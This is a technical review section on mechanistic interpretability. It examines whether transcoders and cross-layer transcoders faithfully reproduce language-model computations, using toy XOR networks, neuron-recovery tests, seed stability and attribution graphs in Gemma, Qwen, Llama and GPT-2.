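A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to depart from the original, as the shortened chain of Copenhagen features suggested. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested whether training makes use of this freedom. They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes

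$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is +1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, two for each XOR:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has a single neuron that combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Here are the values for one input that makes the expression true and one that makes it false:

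| a, b, c, d | a XOR b | c XOR d | e, f, g, h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | True | True | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | True | False | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The second layer subtracts 1 from its input. In the first case the input is 1 + 1, which leaves 1, and in the second it is only 1, which leaves 0. The network therefore needs both layers and cannot produce the answer if the second layer's neuron is removed.

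Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 available features per layer and a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on all 16 possible inputs. Both reproduced the two layers' outputs perfectly. The second PLT took its input from e, f, g and h and activated only when the whole expression was true, as the original neuron does.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them correspond to the four input combinations that make the expression true, and they write both the intermediate values and the final answer. Each of the other four detects that one of the XORs is false and cancels the corresponding intermediate values. These four also push the final answer down, so on inputs that make the expression false, they offset any of the first four that are active. The CLT has turned the calculation into a lookup table, and an attribution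 graph based on it would show the answer coming straight from the inputs.

### Why extra decoders are almost free

The cause lies in how the sparsity penalty treats features that write to several layers. In the training method that Lange and colleagues took from Anthropic, the penalty on an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, that combined length is

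$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}$$

If the penalty is proportional to the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors, and each vector has length 1, one feature that writes to 16 layers has a penalty of 4, while 16 separate features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 16. Adding a second decoder vector of length 0.5 to a feature that has one of length 1 raises the combined length by only 12%. A TopK transcoder limits the number of active features and ignores the length of their decoders, so extra decoders add no penalty.

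The sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so it can favour a shortcut over the original steps even when the shortcut needs far more features, as long as the CLT has enough of them. With ten XORs instead of two, 1,024 different inputs would make the expression true. A lookup table would need a feature for each, while the original design would need 20 neurons in the first layer and one in the second. But 11 of those neurons would be active on every true input, whereas the lookup table would use only one feature at a time.

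Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may not be feasible for real language models, whose inputs vary far more than 16 combinations of four numbers. A CLT could still use shortcuts for the most common combinations, much as Olah's transcoder memorised the repeated input. Lange and colleagues also report preliminary signs of such shortcuts in language models.

The most direct remedy proposed is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately and add the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to N layers is N. This was untested when proposed, and another researcher's informal trial on a Qwen 3 model made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but it wouldn't have helped in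 the XOR network, where the shortcut skips only one step between neighbouring layers.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the answers are right?

The CLT got every answer right, so one reader of this work questioned whether its unfaithfulness mattered. The reader thought unfaithfulness was a problem only if it led to wrong predictions about inputs outside the training data, and suggested a simple test: give the network values other than +1 and −1 and see whether the CLT still agreed with the network.

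The researchers liked the test but rejected the definition. They replied that two programs can both multiply any two numbers correctly even if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school, so agreement on new inputs can't prove that two mechanisms are the same. In their view, a CLT should show how the original model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction isn't enough for that.

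The XOR network itself provides a good example. Suppose we compute the final answer in one step, with four features that take the original inputs directly:

$$i = \sum_{\pm,\,\pm} \text{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\,\pm(c-d)-3\big)$$

The sum has one term for each combination of signs. This is not the CLT that Lange and colleagues trained, but it skips the intermediate step in the same way. It also gives exactly the same answer as the original network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including the infinitely many that neither was designed for. Only more unusual tests separate them:

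| Test | Original answer | One-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs 1, −0.8, 1, −0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Inputs 2, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inputs 1, −1, −1, 1, with e set to 0 between the layers | 0 | 1 |

The reader's test would detect a difference only if it used values outside this range. The last row shows why the difference can matter even to someone who cares only about correct predictions. Removing an intermediate result changes the original network's answer, but the one-step version computes the answer without that result, so someone relying on the one-step version would expect the removal to have no effect. Researchers who want to edit or monitor an intermediate step of a model need to know whether that step exists and whether the answer depends on it.

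The one-step version is just as good, though, for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers within the usual range, so the dispute is partly about what the explanation is for.

### How well a transcoder recovers known neurons

Hand-built networks are tiny, and their designers can choose a mechanism that a particular method is likely to miss. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) offers a less artificial test because its network was trained on natural language, though only simple children's stories. The network has five layers, and at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a token position. These neurons are much easier to interpret than those of ordinary networks. They scored 0.866 in an automated test where guessing scores 0.5, compared with 0.605 for a network of similar quality without the limit.

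Each neuron has a key vector, which determines what activates it, and a value vector, which it adds to the output. The researchers gave a transcoder and an SAE the same number of features as the middle layer has neurons and the same number of active features, so the transcoder could in principle have reproduced the layer exactly. They then looked for the learned vector most similar to each true one and averaged these similarities over all N neurons:

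$$\text{recovery} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Here u_i is a true vector and r_j is a learned one, so perfect recovery gives a score of 1. After training, the transcoder's error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. The transcoder also recovered the value vectors better, with a score of 0.709 against the SAE's 0.465.

Even so, the transcoder fell well short of full recovery. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, and the lower score of 0.564 for the key vectors corresponds to about 56°. By chance, 8,192 random directions in the 256 dimensions of this network's residual stream would score about 0.24. The transcoder explained 99% of the layer's output, but on average its features responded to noticeably different directions from the neurons it was imitating.

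The score counts every neuron equally, while reconstruction error depends mostly on neurons that are often active, so the transcoder may have recovered those neurons almost perfectly and the rarely active ones badly. About 3.5% of the network's neurons were practically never active, which is too few to explain the gap. On the other hand, the score may overstate the recovery because it matches keys and values separately. It can pair a neuron's key with one feature and its value with another, but a real copy of the neuron would need both in the same feature.

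Two replacements can copy a layer's output about equally well but differ in how closely their parts resemble the original's. In the additional training runs, a transcoder variant that learns nested groups of features had a reconstruction error of 0.036, about the same as the standard SAE's. But its recovery score for value vectors was 0.559, compared with 0.464 for the SAE.

The researchers argue that an SAE can use convenient directions that don't match the mechanism, while a transcoder "cannot resort to such solutions" because it has to reproduce the layer's behaviour. The results fit the claim about SAEs, but the claim about transcoders seems too strong. A transcoder has less freedom than an SAE, but with a score of 0.564 for the keys, it could still be using many convenient directions.

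The conditions also favoured the transcoder, because the original layer was a sum of a few sparse contributions and the researchers knew how many there were. An ordinary MLP layer may have no such structure, and nobody knows the correct number of features in advance. Recovery could therefore be worse in ordinary models, although it would be harder to define what the transcoder should recover.

A second experiment in the same study replaced the sparse layer with a dense one that had 1,024 neurons, an eighth as many as the sparse layer, and no limit on how many could be active. After training on the original layer's inputs and outputs, the dense layer had an error of 0.078. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One dense neuron combined original neurons for parts of the body, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of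 time.

Someone who studied only this replacement would conclude that the layer has polysemantic neurons, although the original layer's neurons are mostly easy to interpret. The usual worry about transcoders is the reverse, that they might divide a dense computation into neat features it doesn't have. In both cases, the form of the replacement influences the kind of units researchers find.

### A partly known mechanism in GPT-2

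The year-completion task allows a similar comparison in an ordinary language model, because Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already identified neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the start of the war and promote later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* measured the effects of a CLT's features in the same way, using about 100 different starting years.

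The known neurons promoted different answers depending on the starting year, whereas some CLT features promote large numbers whatever the starting year is. One of these features could promote an answer of 62 even when the starting year is 90. Other CLT features, such as the one for years close to 11, cover only a small part of the task.

These features may still perform the comparison together, even if few of them do it alone. Goodfire's method also made narrow features more likely to appear, because it selected features using a single prompt about the year 1711, while the earlier study combined results from many prompts. To find out whether the CLT divided the same mechanism differently or learned another one, researchers could add up the effects of all the relevant features for each starting year and compare the totals with those of the neurons.

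### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

The most thorough test of whether a simplification still works on new kinds of input is in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, where Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) compressed parts of small trained transformers and compared the simplified models with the originals. They simplified attention heads rather than MLP layers, so their results show what can go wrong with simplified models in general, but not how often it happens with transcoders.

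They first trained two-layer models to complete sequences of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket and had up to ten levels of nesting. To choose a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer appears to calculate the nesting depth at each position, and an attention head in the second layer uses this depth to find the right bracket.

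An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to, and attends most strongly where they match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions that account for most of their variation. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar vectors caused the same kind of failure.

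The gap also appeared with deeper nesting, where the original model was right about 75% of the time. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels that the original handled correctly. The researchers think the simplified vectors keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose finer distinctions. This may be enough for familiar sequences, but in deeper ones the head may attend to a bracket two levels away, which will usually be of the wrong type.

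Another simplification had the opposite effect. Earlier work found that transformers trained on such sequences put almost all of their final layer's attention on the most recent unmatched bracket, so Friedman and colleagues changed the head to attend only to the best match. This version agreed with the original on familiar and new structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone who studied it would have overestimated the original's ability there. Since this simplification wasn't fitted to any data, training data alone can't explain every difference between a simplified model and the original.

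The researchers repeated the experiment with four-layer models that predicted the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head that seemed to copy such words reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

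Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations that could also apply to transcoders. The first is that fitting a simplification to narrow data does not ensure that it preserves what the model needs only for other data, in which case more varied data might help. The second is that a feature can be important for new inputs but account for little of the variation in the model's activations. A method that minimises squared error may omit such a feature even if the training data includes examples of it.

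Their models were small, and they simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger differences. A similar experiment would train transcoders on one programming language and then measure how often the altered model agreed with the original on several others.

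## Comparisons with the neurons and derivatives of trained models

In an ordinary language model, researchers have no known mechanism to check a transcoder against, but they have the original weights. The weights show what makes each neuron respond, what it writes to the residual stream, and how the layer's output changes with its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski used this information to examine transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, and that the rest have little visible connection to the original layer.

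This result is awkward because researchers built transcoders to avoid having to interpret neurons. If it holds, a transcoder's most trustworthy features are the ones that add least to what researchers can already learn from the neurons.

### What counts as a copy of a neuron

The MLP layers in these models are gated. Each neuron i takes two dot products with the layer's input x and multiplies them, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function σ:

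$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w^{\text{gate}}_i \cdot x, \qquad u_i = w^{\text{up}}_i \cdot x$$

When g_i is large, σ(g_i) is close to g_i, so the activation is roughly

$$g_i u_i = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u_i+g_i)^2 - (u_i-g_i)^2\right]$$

A large positive activation therefore comes mainly from the sum of the two dot products, and a large negative one from their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign, with encoder directions w^up + w^gate and w^up − w^gate. The two units write along the neuron's output vector with opposite signs.

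A transcoder feature is called a neuron feature if its encoder has a high cosine similarity to a neuron's encoder direction and its decoder has a high cosine similarity to the same neuron's output vector. The threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches can't arise by chance. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions and 20,480 encoder directions per layer, so a random vector's best match among them would have a cosine of about 0.08. But 0.7 is a fairly loose threshold for calling a feature a copy of a neuron, because about half of the feature's squared length can still be orthogonal to the neuron's direction.

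Neuron features also tend to be active on the same tokens as their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the probability that a neuron is more active at a random token where the feature is on than at one where the feature is off, which would be 0.5 by chance. Among pairs with similar decoders, this probability was typically 0.98 or higher if the encoders had a cosine of at least 0.7, but only about 0.61 if the cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5. A neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so even a close copy covers only part of what the neuron does.

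### How common neuron features are

Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that they account for over half of all activations in late layers. The exact share depends a lot on the threshold and on which layers count as late:

| Transcoder for | Threshold 0.6, one layer two thirds of the way up | Threshold 0.7, average over the second half |
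|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (CLT) | 38% | 25% |

On the stricter measure, neuron features supplied more than half of the late activations in seven of the 13 transcoders. Their share was lower in the first half of the models, ranging from 10% to 46%, possibly because early neurons are more polysemantic and a transcoder therefore gains less by copying them.

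Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. In the last third of the layers, neuron features made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for eight of the nine transcoders tested, and about 38% for the ninth. In the first third, they never made up more than 33%. Keeping only the most influential nodes usually had little effect on the share in the last third but lowered it in the first third. Many of the later nodes in a graph can therefore be checked directly against the weights, but most of the earlier ones can't.

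### Which features match the Jacobian

A feature that resembles no single neuron might still reproduce part of the layer's computation by combining several neurons. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could test this by adding up the terms of the neuron features and those of the other features separately and comparing each sum with the original layer's Jacobian.

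At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian alignment was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and its neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other features. Six Gemma transcoders showed this pattern in their late layers, except in the last few, where the other features matched somewhat better. The reason for this exception is unknown.

The equal scores also indicate how much the other features contribute to the transcoder's own Jacobian. Suppose their part is r times as long as the neuron features' part and perpendicular to it. The alignment of the whole is then

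$$\frac{0.3 + 0.05\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

If the two parts were equally long, the score would fall to 0.25. It stays at 0.3 or above only if r is no more than about a third. The scores are rounded averages, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that small changes to the input affect the transcoder's output mainly through its neuron features.

A score of 0.3 sounds poor, but no sparse transcoder could reach 1. With k active features, the transcoder's Jacobian has a rank of at most k, and the best possible alignment is

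$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

where the σ_i are the singular values of the original Jacobian, from largest to smallest. If the layer were equally sensitive in all 2,560 directions, a transcoder with 47 active features could score at most 0.14. The real Jacobian is clearly more concentrated than that. A fairer standard is an equal number of the layer's own most active neurons. In late layers, they scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most of the way to the theoretical limit.

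However, this test favours neuron features because the original Jacobian is a sum with one term per neuron. A feature that combines weak responses from hundreds of neurons could be real and still have low alignment. Part of the mismatch could be desirable if, as Olah expects, the original Jacobian contains side effects of superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that they tested only derivatives, not responses to larger interventions, and only JumpReLU transcoders.

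### Do the same features return after retraining?

If a feature reflects something in the original layer, it should appear again in another training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same feature in the other run.

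| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Share of the dictionary | Share of activations | Neuron features among the recurring ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 131,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 262,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

At every transcoder size, about nine in ten neuron features recurred in the other run. Among the remaining features, the share that recurred fell from about 9% in the smallest transcoder to 1% in the largest. Features without a close match in the other run produced at least 70% of all activations at every size. An explanation that relies on such features might look quite different if someone retrained the transcoder.

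Shabalin and Piotrowski note that even the largest transcoder found only 22,000 recurring features, close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since fewer than half of the recurring features were neuron features.

A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features gave a very different result. It had about 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones, so more than 50,000 recurring features did not resemble any neuron. This contradicts the paper's broader claim that only neuron features recur. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they cannot explain these features, which could represent real combinations of neurons or be artefacts that this kind of training reliably produces.

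### Features that hardly move during training

Many features fail to recur in TopK transcoders, perhaps partly because training barely changes them. In a transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended up almost perpendicular to their random starting vectors. The encoders of the other features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting vectors, and many had a cosine above 0.8. Two unrelated vectors in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

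This alone can make a feature fail the seed test. Suppose an encoder keeps a cosine of c with its starting vector in both runs, and everything else about it is identical. Because the two starting vectors are unrelated, the trained encoders have a cosine of only

$$1 - c^2$$

For c = 0.48, this is 0.77, barely above the threshold. If c exceeds about 0.55, the feature fails no matter what it learned. For non-neuron features, c was spread almost evenly over its whole range, so a large share of them could not have passed. Poor recurrence and closeness to the starting values are therefore not two independent signs that these features are arbitrary.

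Longer training might help. These transcoders were trained on about 490 million tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma 2. In the one JumpReLU run with saved starting values, most active features moved far from those values, including features that matched no neuron.

The usual quality scores would not reveal the problem either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of SAEs whose encoders or decoders stayed at or near random values. Some reconstructed activations as well as fully trained SAEs did, and their features had comparable interpretability scores. These included features for expressions about future deadlines and for words describing kindness. Such descriptions would give a reader no reason to suspect that training had hardly changed part of the SAE.

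The features a transcoder learns can also depend on its starting values. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The quality of the copy hardly changed. With 32 active features, FVU rose from 0.195 to 0.209, KL divergence fell from 1.29 to 1.16, and Jacobian alignment rose from 0.225 to 0.238. Transcoders can thus copy a layer about equally well with very different features, so the training loss is a poor guide to which features are right.

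### A more encouraging result from a small model

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared transcoders across random seeds, but their results look much better. The best matches between two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 for PLTs trained on layer outputs, compared with 0.44 for PLTs trained end to end. For CLTs, the averages were 0.61 and 0.35.

The training objective affects stability in this model, but it can't explain why Shabalin and Piotrowski found so few recurring features, since they also trained their transcoders on layer outputs. Their result should therefore be compared with the 0.81 figure.

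Some of the disagreement comes from the measure, because an average cosine can be high even if many features fall below a threshold. If a share p of the features has a cosine above 0.7, the average can be at most p + 0.7(1 − p), so an average of 0.81 guarantees only that p is at least 37%. This isn't far above the 30% in Shabalin and Piotrowski's smallest transcoder, where the encoder and decoder both had to match. The true share is probably well above 37%, though, because it would be that low only if every matching feature had a cosine of 1 and every other feature were just below the threshold.

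Dictionary size probably matters too. Recurrence fell steeply as Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders grew from 13 to about 410 features per model dimension. To study the effect of size, Bushnaq and colleagues compared PLTs with 4,000 and 32,000 features, or about 5 and 43 per dimension. They found that 57% of the features in the smaller dictionary had more than one match in the larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them into narrower versions. If a broad feature can split in many ways, two large dictionaries can differ in more ways than two small ones.

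The model's size could also contribute to the gap, since Bushnaq and colleagues studied a network with 67 million parameters and Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion. Nobody has yet trained the same kind of transcoder on both models and applied both measures. I suspect that the measure and the dictionary size explain more of the gap than the model does, but unfinished training might matter just as much.

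Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give agreement between seeds. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case two good runs could disagree. Their method, VPD, scored only about 0.5 for agreement even though it splits the original weights. Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, because two runs with the same training objective can share a bias.

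### Testing the features on addition

Interventions can show whether neuron features affect the original model's behaviour. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, which write into a 16-dimensional subspace. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on addition from about 94% to 23.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features that write into the same subspace. In the largest published transcoder they tested, with 131,000 features, they found 87. Of these, 63 had decoders that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. The researchers then subtracted the features' contributions from the original layer's output:

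| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| 24 less aligned features | No noticeable change |
| 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

The paper's main text says that removing neuron features lowered accuracy to 30.6%, but its appendix shows that this required removing all 87 features. Removing only the 63 closely aligned ones lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the other 24 artefacts of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no effect. Yet removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points. The 24 may partly duplicate the information in the 63, in a copy that the model needs only when the 63 are missing.

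The experiment is good evidence that the transcoder found the right part of the layer, since 87 features out of 131,000 did almost as much damage as the 28 neurons. It is weaker evidence that only the copies of neurons matter.

Another case study connects transcoder features with neurons. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the position of a character within a line of text. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the eight features at layer 20 with the clearest peaks at particular positions, and seven of them followed the response of a single neuron. A looser search over all layers gave 142 candidates. Only 27 of these were neuron features, but many of the 142 had no sharp peak.

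### Concepts that no single neuron represents

The strongest evidence for the remaining features comes from pairs of words such as "social security" and "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such pairs and, for each, looked for the single unit that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this unit contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder features and none of the chosen neurons.

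The neurons still contained most of the information, since a simple classifier recognised the pairs almost perfectly when it used eight neurons instead of one. The transcoder therefore seems to gather into one feature information that the layer spreads over several neurons, as transcoders are designed to do.

This benefit depends on how the transcoder was trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the check succeeded for 2.6% of the pairs with a standard TopK transcoder and for 21.7% with a variant that learns nested groups of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the concepts that transcoders find. A feature for "social security" could reflect a step in the model's computation or be one entry in a lookup table that only the transcoder uses.

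An example involving the colour red makes the first possibility more plausible. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", it activates a neuron that responds to "red" and "transparent", a neuron for colours in general, and one for words that sound like "red" or "ted". One of the researchers' transcoders had a feature whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". Its decoder had a cosine of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The largest weights were on the neuron for "red" and "transparent" and the one for colours, so the feature could plausibly stand for the concept they share.

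A feature like this doesn't count as a neuron feature, even though it has a clear basis in the original weights, so the definition may miss other faithful features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained a gated MLP to copy the outputs of a layer of Gemma 3 4B, using the same architecture and width as that layer. Even this copy closely matched only 73% of the original neurons. A copy a quarter as wide matched 6% but still had an FVU below 0.2, and combinations of its neurons reproduced some of the unmatched neurons' effects. An unmatched neuron is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the replacement has lost that neuron's effect.

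### Where cross-layer transcoders put the computation

Comparing a CLT with the neurons in one layer cannot show whether it skips steps between layers, as a CLT did in the small XOR network. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues looked for signs of such skipping in real language models. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small with closely matched settings and 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in all layers.

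They then built attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B with published transcoders. For each graph, they calculated how much of the positive influence on the predicted token came directly from features in the first n layers. This share grew steadily with n for PLTs, whereas nearly all of the influence came from the first two layers for the CLT.

Both results fit the theory that a CLT turns deep computations into shortcuts, but they would also occur if the CLT worked as intended. If several layers of the original model only strengthen the same signal, a CLT can represent it with one early feature, as in the Copenhagen example. The influence would then seem to come from an early layer even though the CLT hadn't skipped a distinct step.

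Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether CLT features that write to many layers resemble neurons. For a feature that reads from layer ℓ, with a decoder vector d_{ℓ'} for each layer ℓ' it writes to, they calculated the share of the squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

$$\frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \lVert d_{\ell'} \rVert^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \lVert d_{\ell'} \rVert^2}$$

A feature's share is the fraction of its total writing strength that goes to later layers, so a feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and four later ones has a share of 0.8. In cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, features with a higher share tended to be less similar to any neuron in the layer they read from. The correlations ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer and model. Most features unlike any neuron had a share above 0.8, while a distinct group of neuron-like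 features in later layers had a share of around 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But each neuron writes only to its own layer's output, so even a feature that correctly combines the computations of several layers would be unlikely to resemble a single neuron. A better test would compare such a feature with the neurons in all the layers it writes to.

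### Two explanations of how a model recites a licence

The choice of transcoder can change the explanation researchers reach. Lange and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT licence, a short text included with much software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the PLT graph, this prediction comes from two groups of features in late layers. One promotes forms of the verb "sell", and the other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, the model uses general knowledge of grammar, and a small memorised component supplies the particular verb.

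The CLT graph has no counterpart to the group for verb lists. Its features for "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which identify individual words or are active on every input. According to this graph, the model looks up a memorised continuation and makes little use of grammar.

Lange and colleagues found that the PLT features for verb lists were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features' effect at moderate strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar result on an invented licence.

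These tests show that the features respond to more than the MIT licence and that the model is sensitive to the directions they write to. But the tests don't show that the original model calculates a separate "list of present-tense verbs" signal while reciting the licence. Pushing the residual stream away from present-tense verbs could change the verb's form even if the model normally gets the whole word from memory.

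Nobody knows how Gemma 2 2B completes the text, so the comparison can't show which account is right. The CLT may have skipped a real intermediate step, or the PLTs may have divided a memorised response into steps that the model doesn't take. Lange and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. This particular CLT may also have failed to learn a feature that a better-trained one would have learned.

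Lange and colleagues propose testing the disagreement directly on the original model by blocking the connection between the layer that supposedly computes an intermediate signal and the later layer that uses it. If the model recites the licence by combining grammar with memory, blocking the verb-list signal should make "sell" less likely. If it only looks up the text, the prediction should hardly change, although blocking the signal should still affect predictions for unfamiliar lists of verbs.
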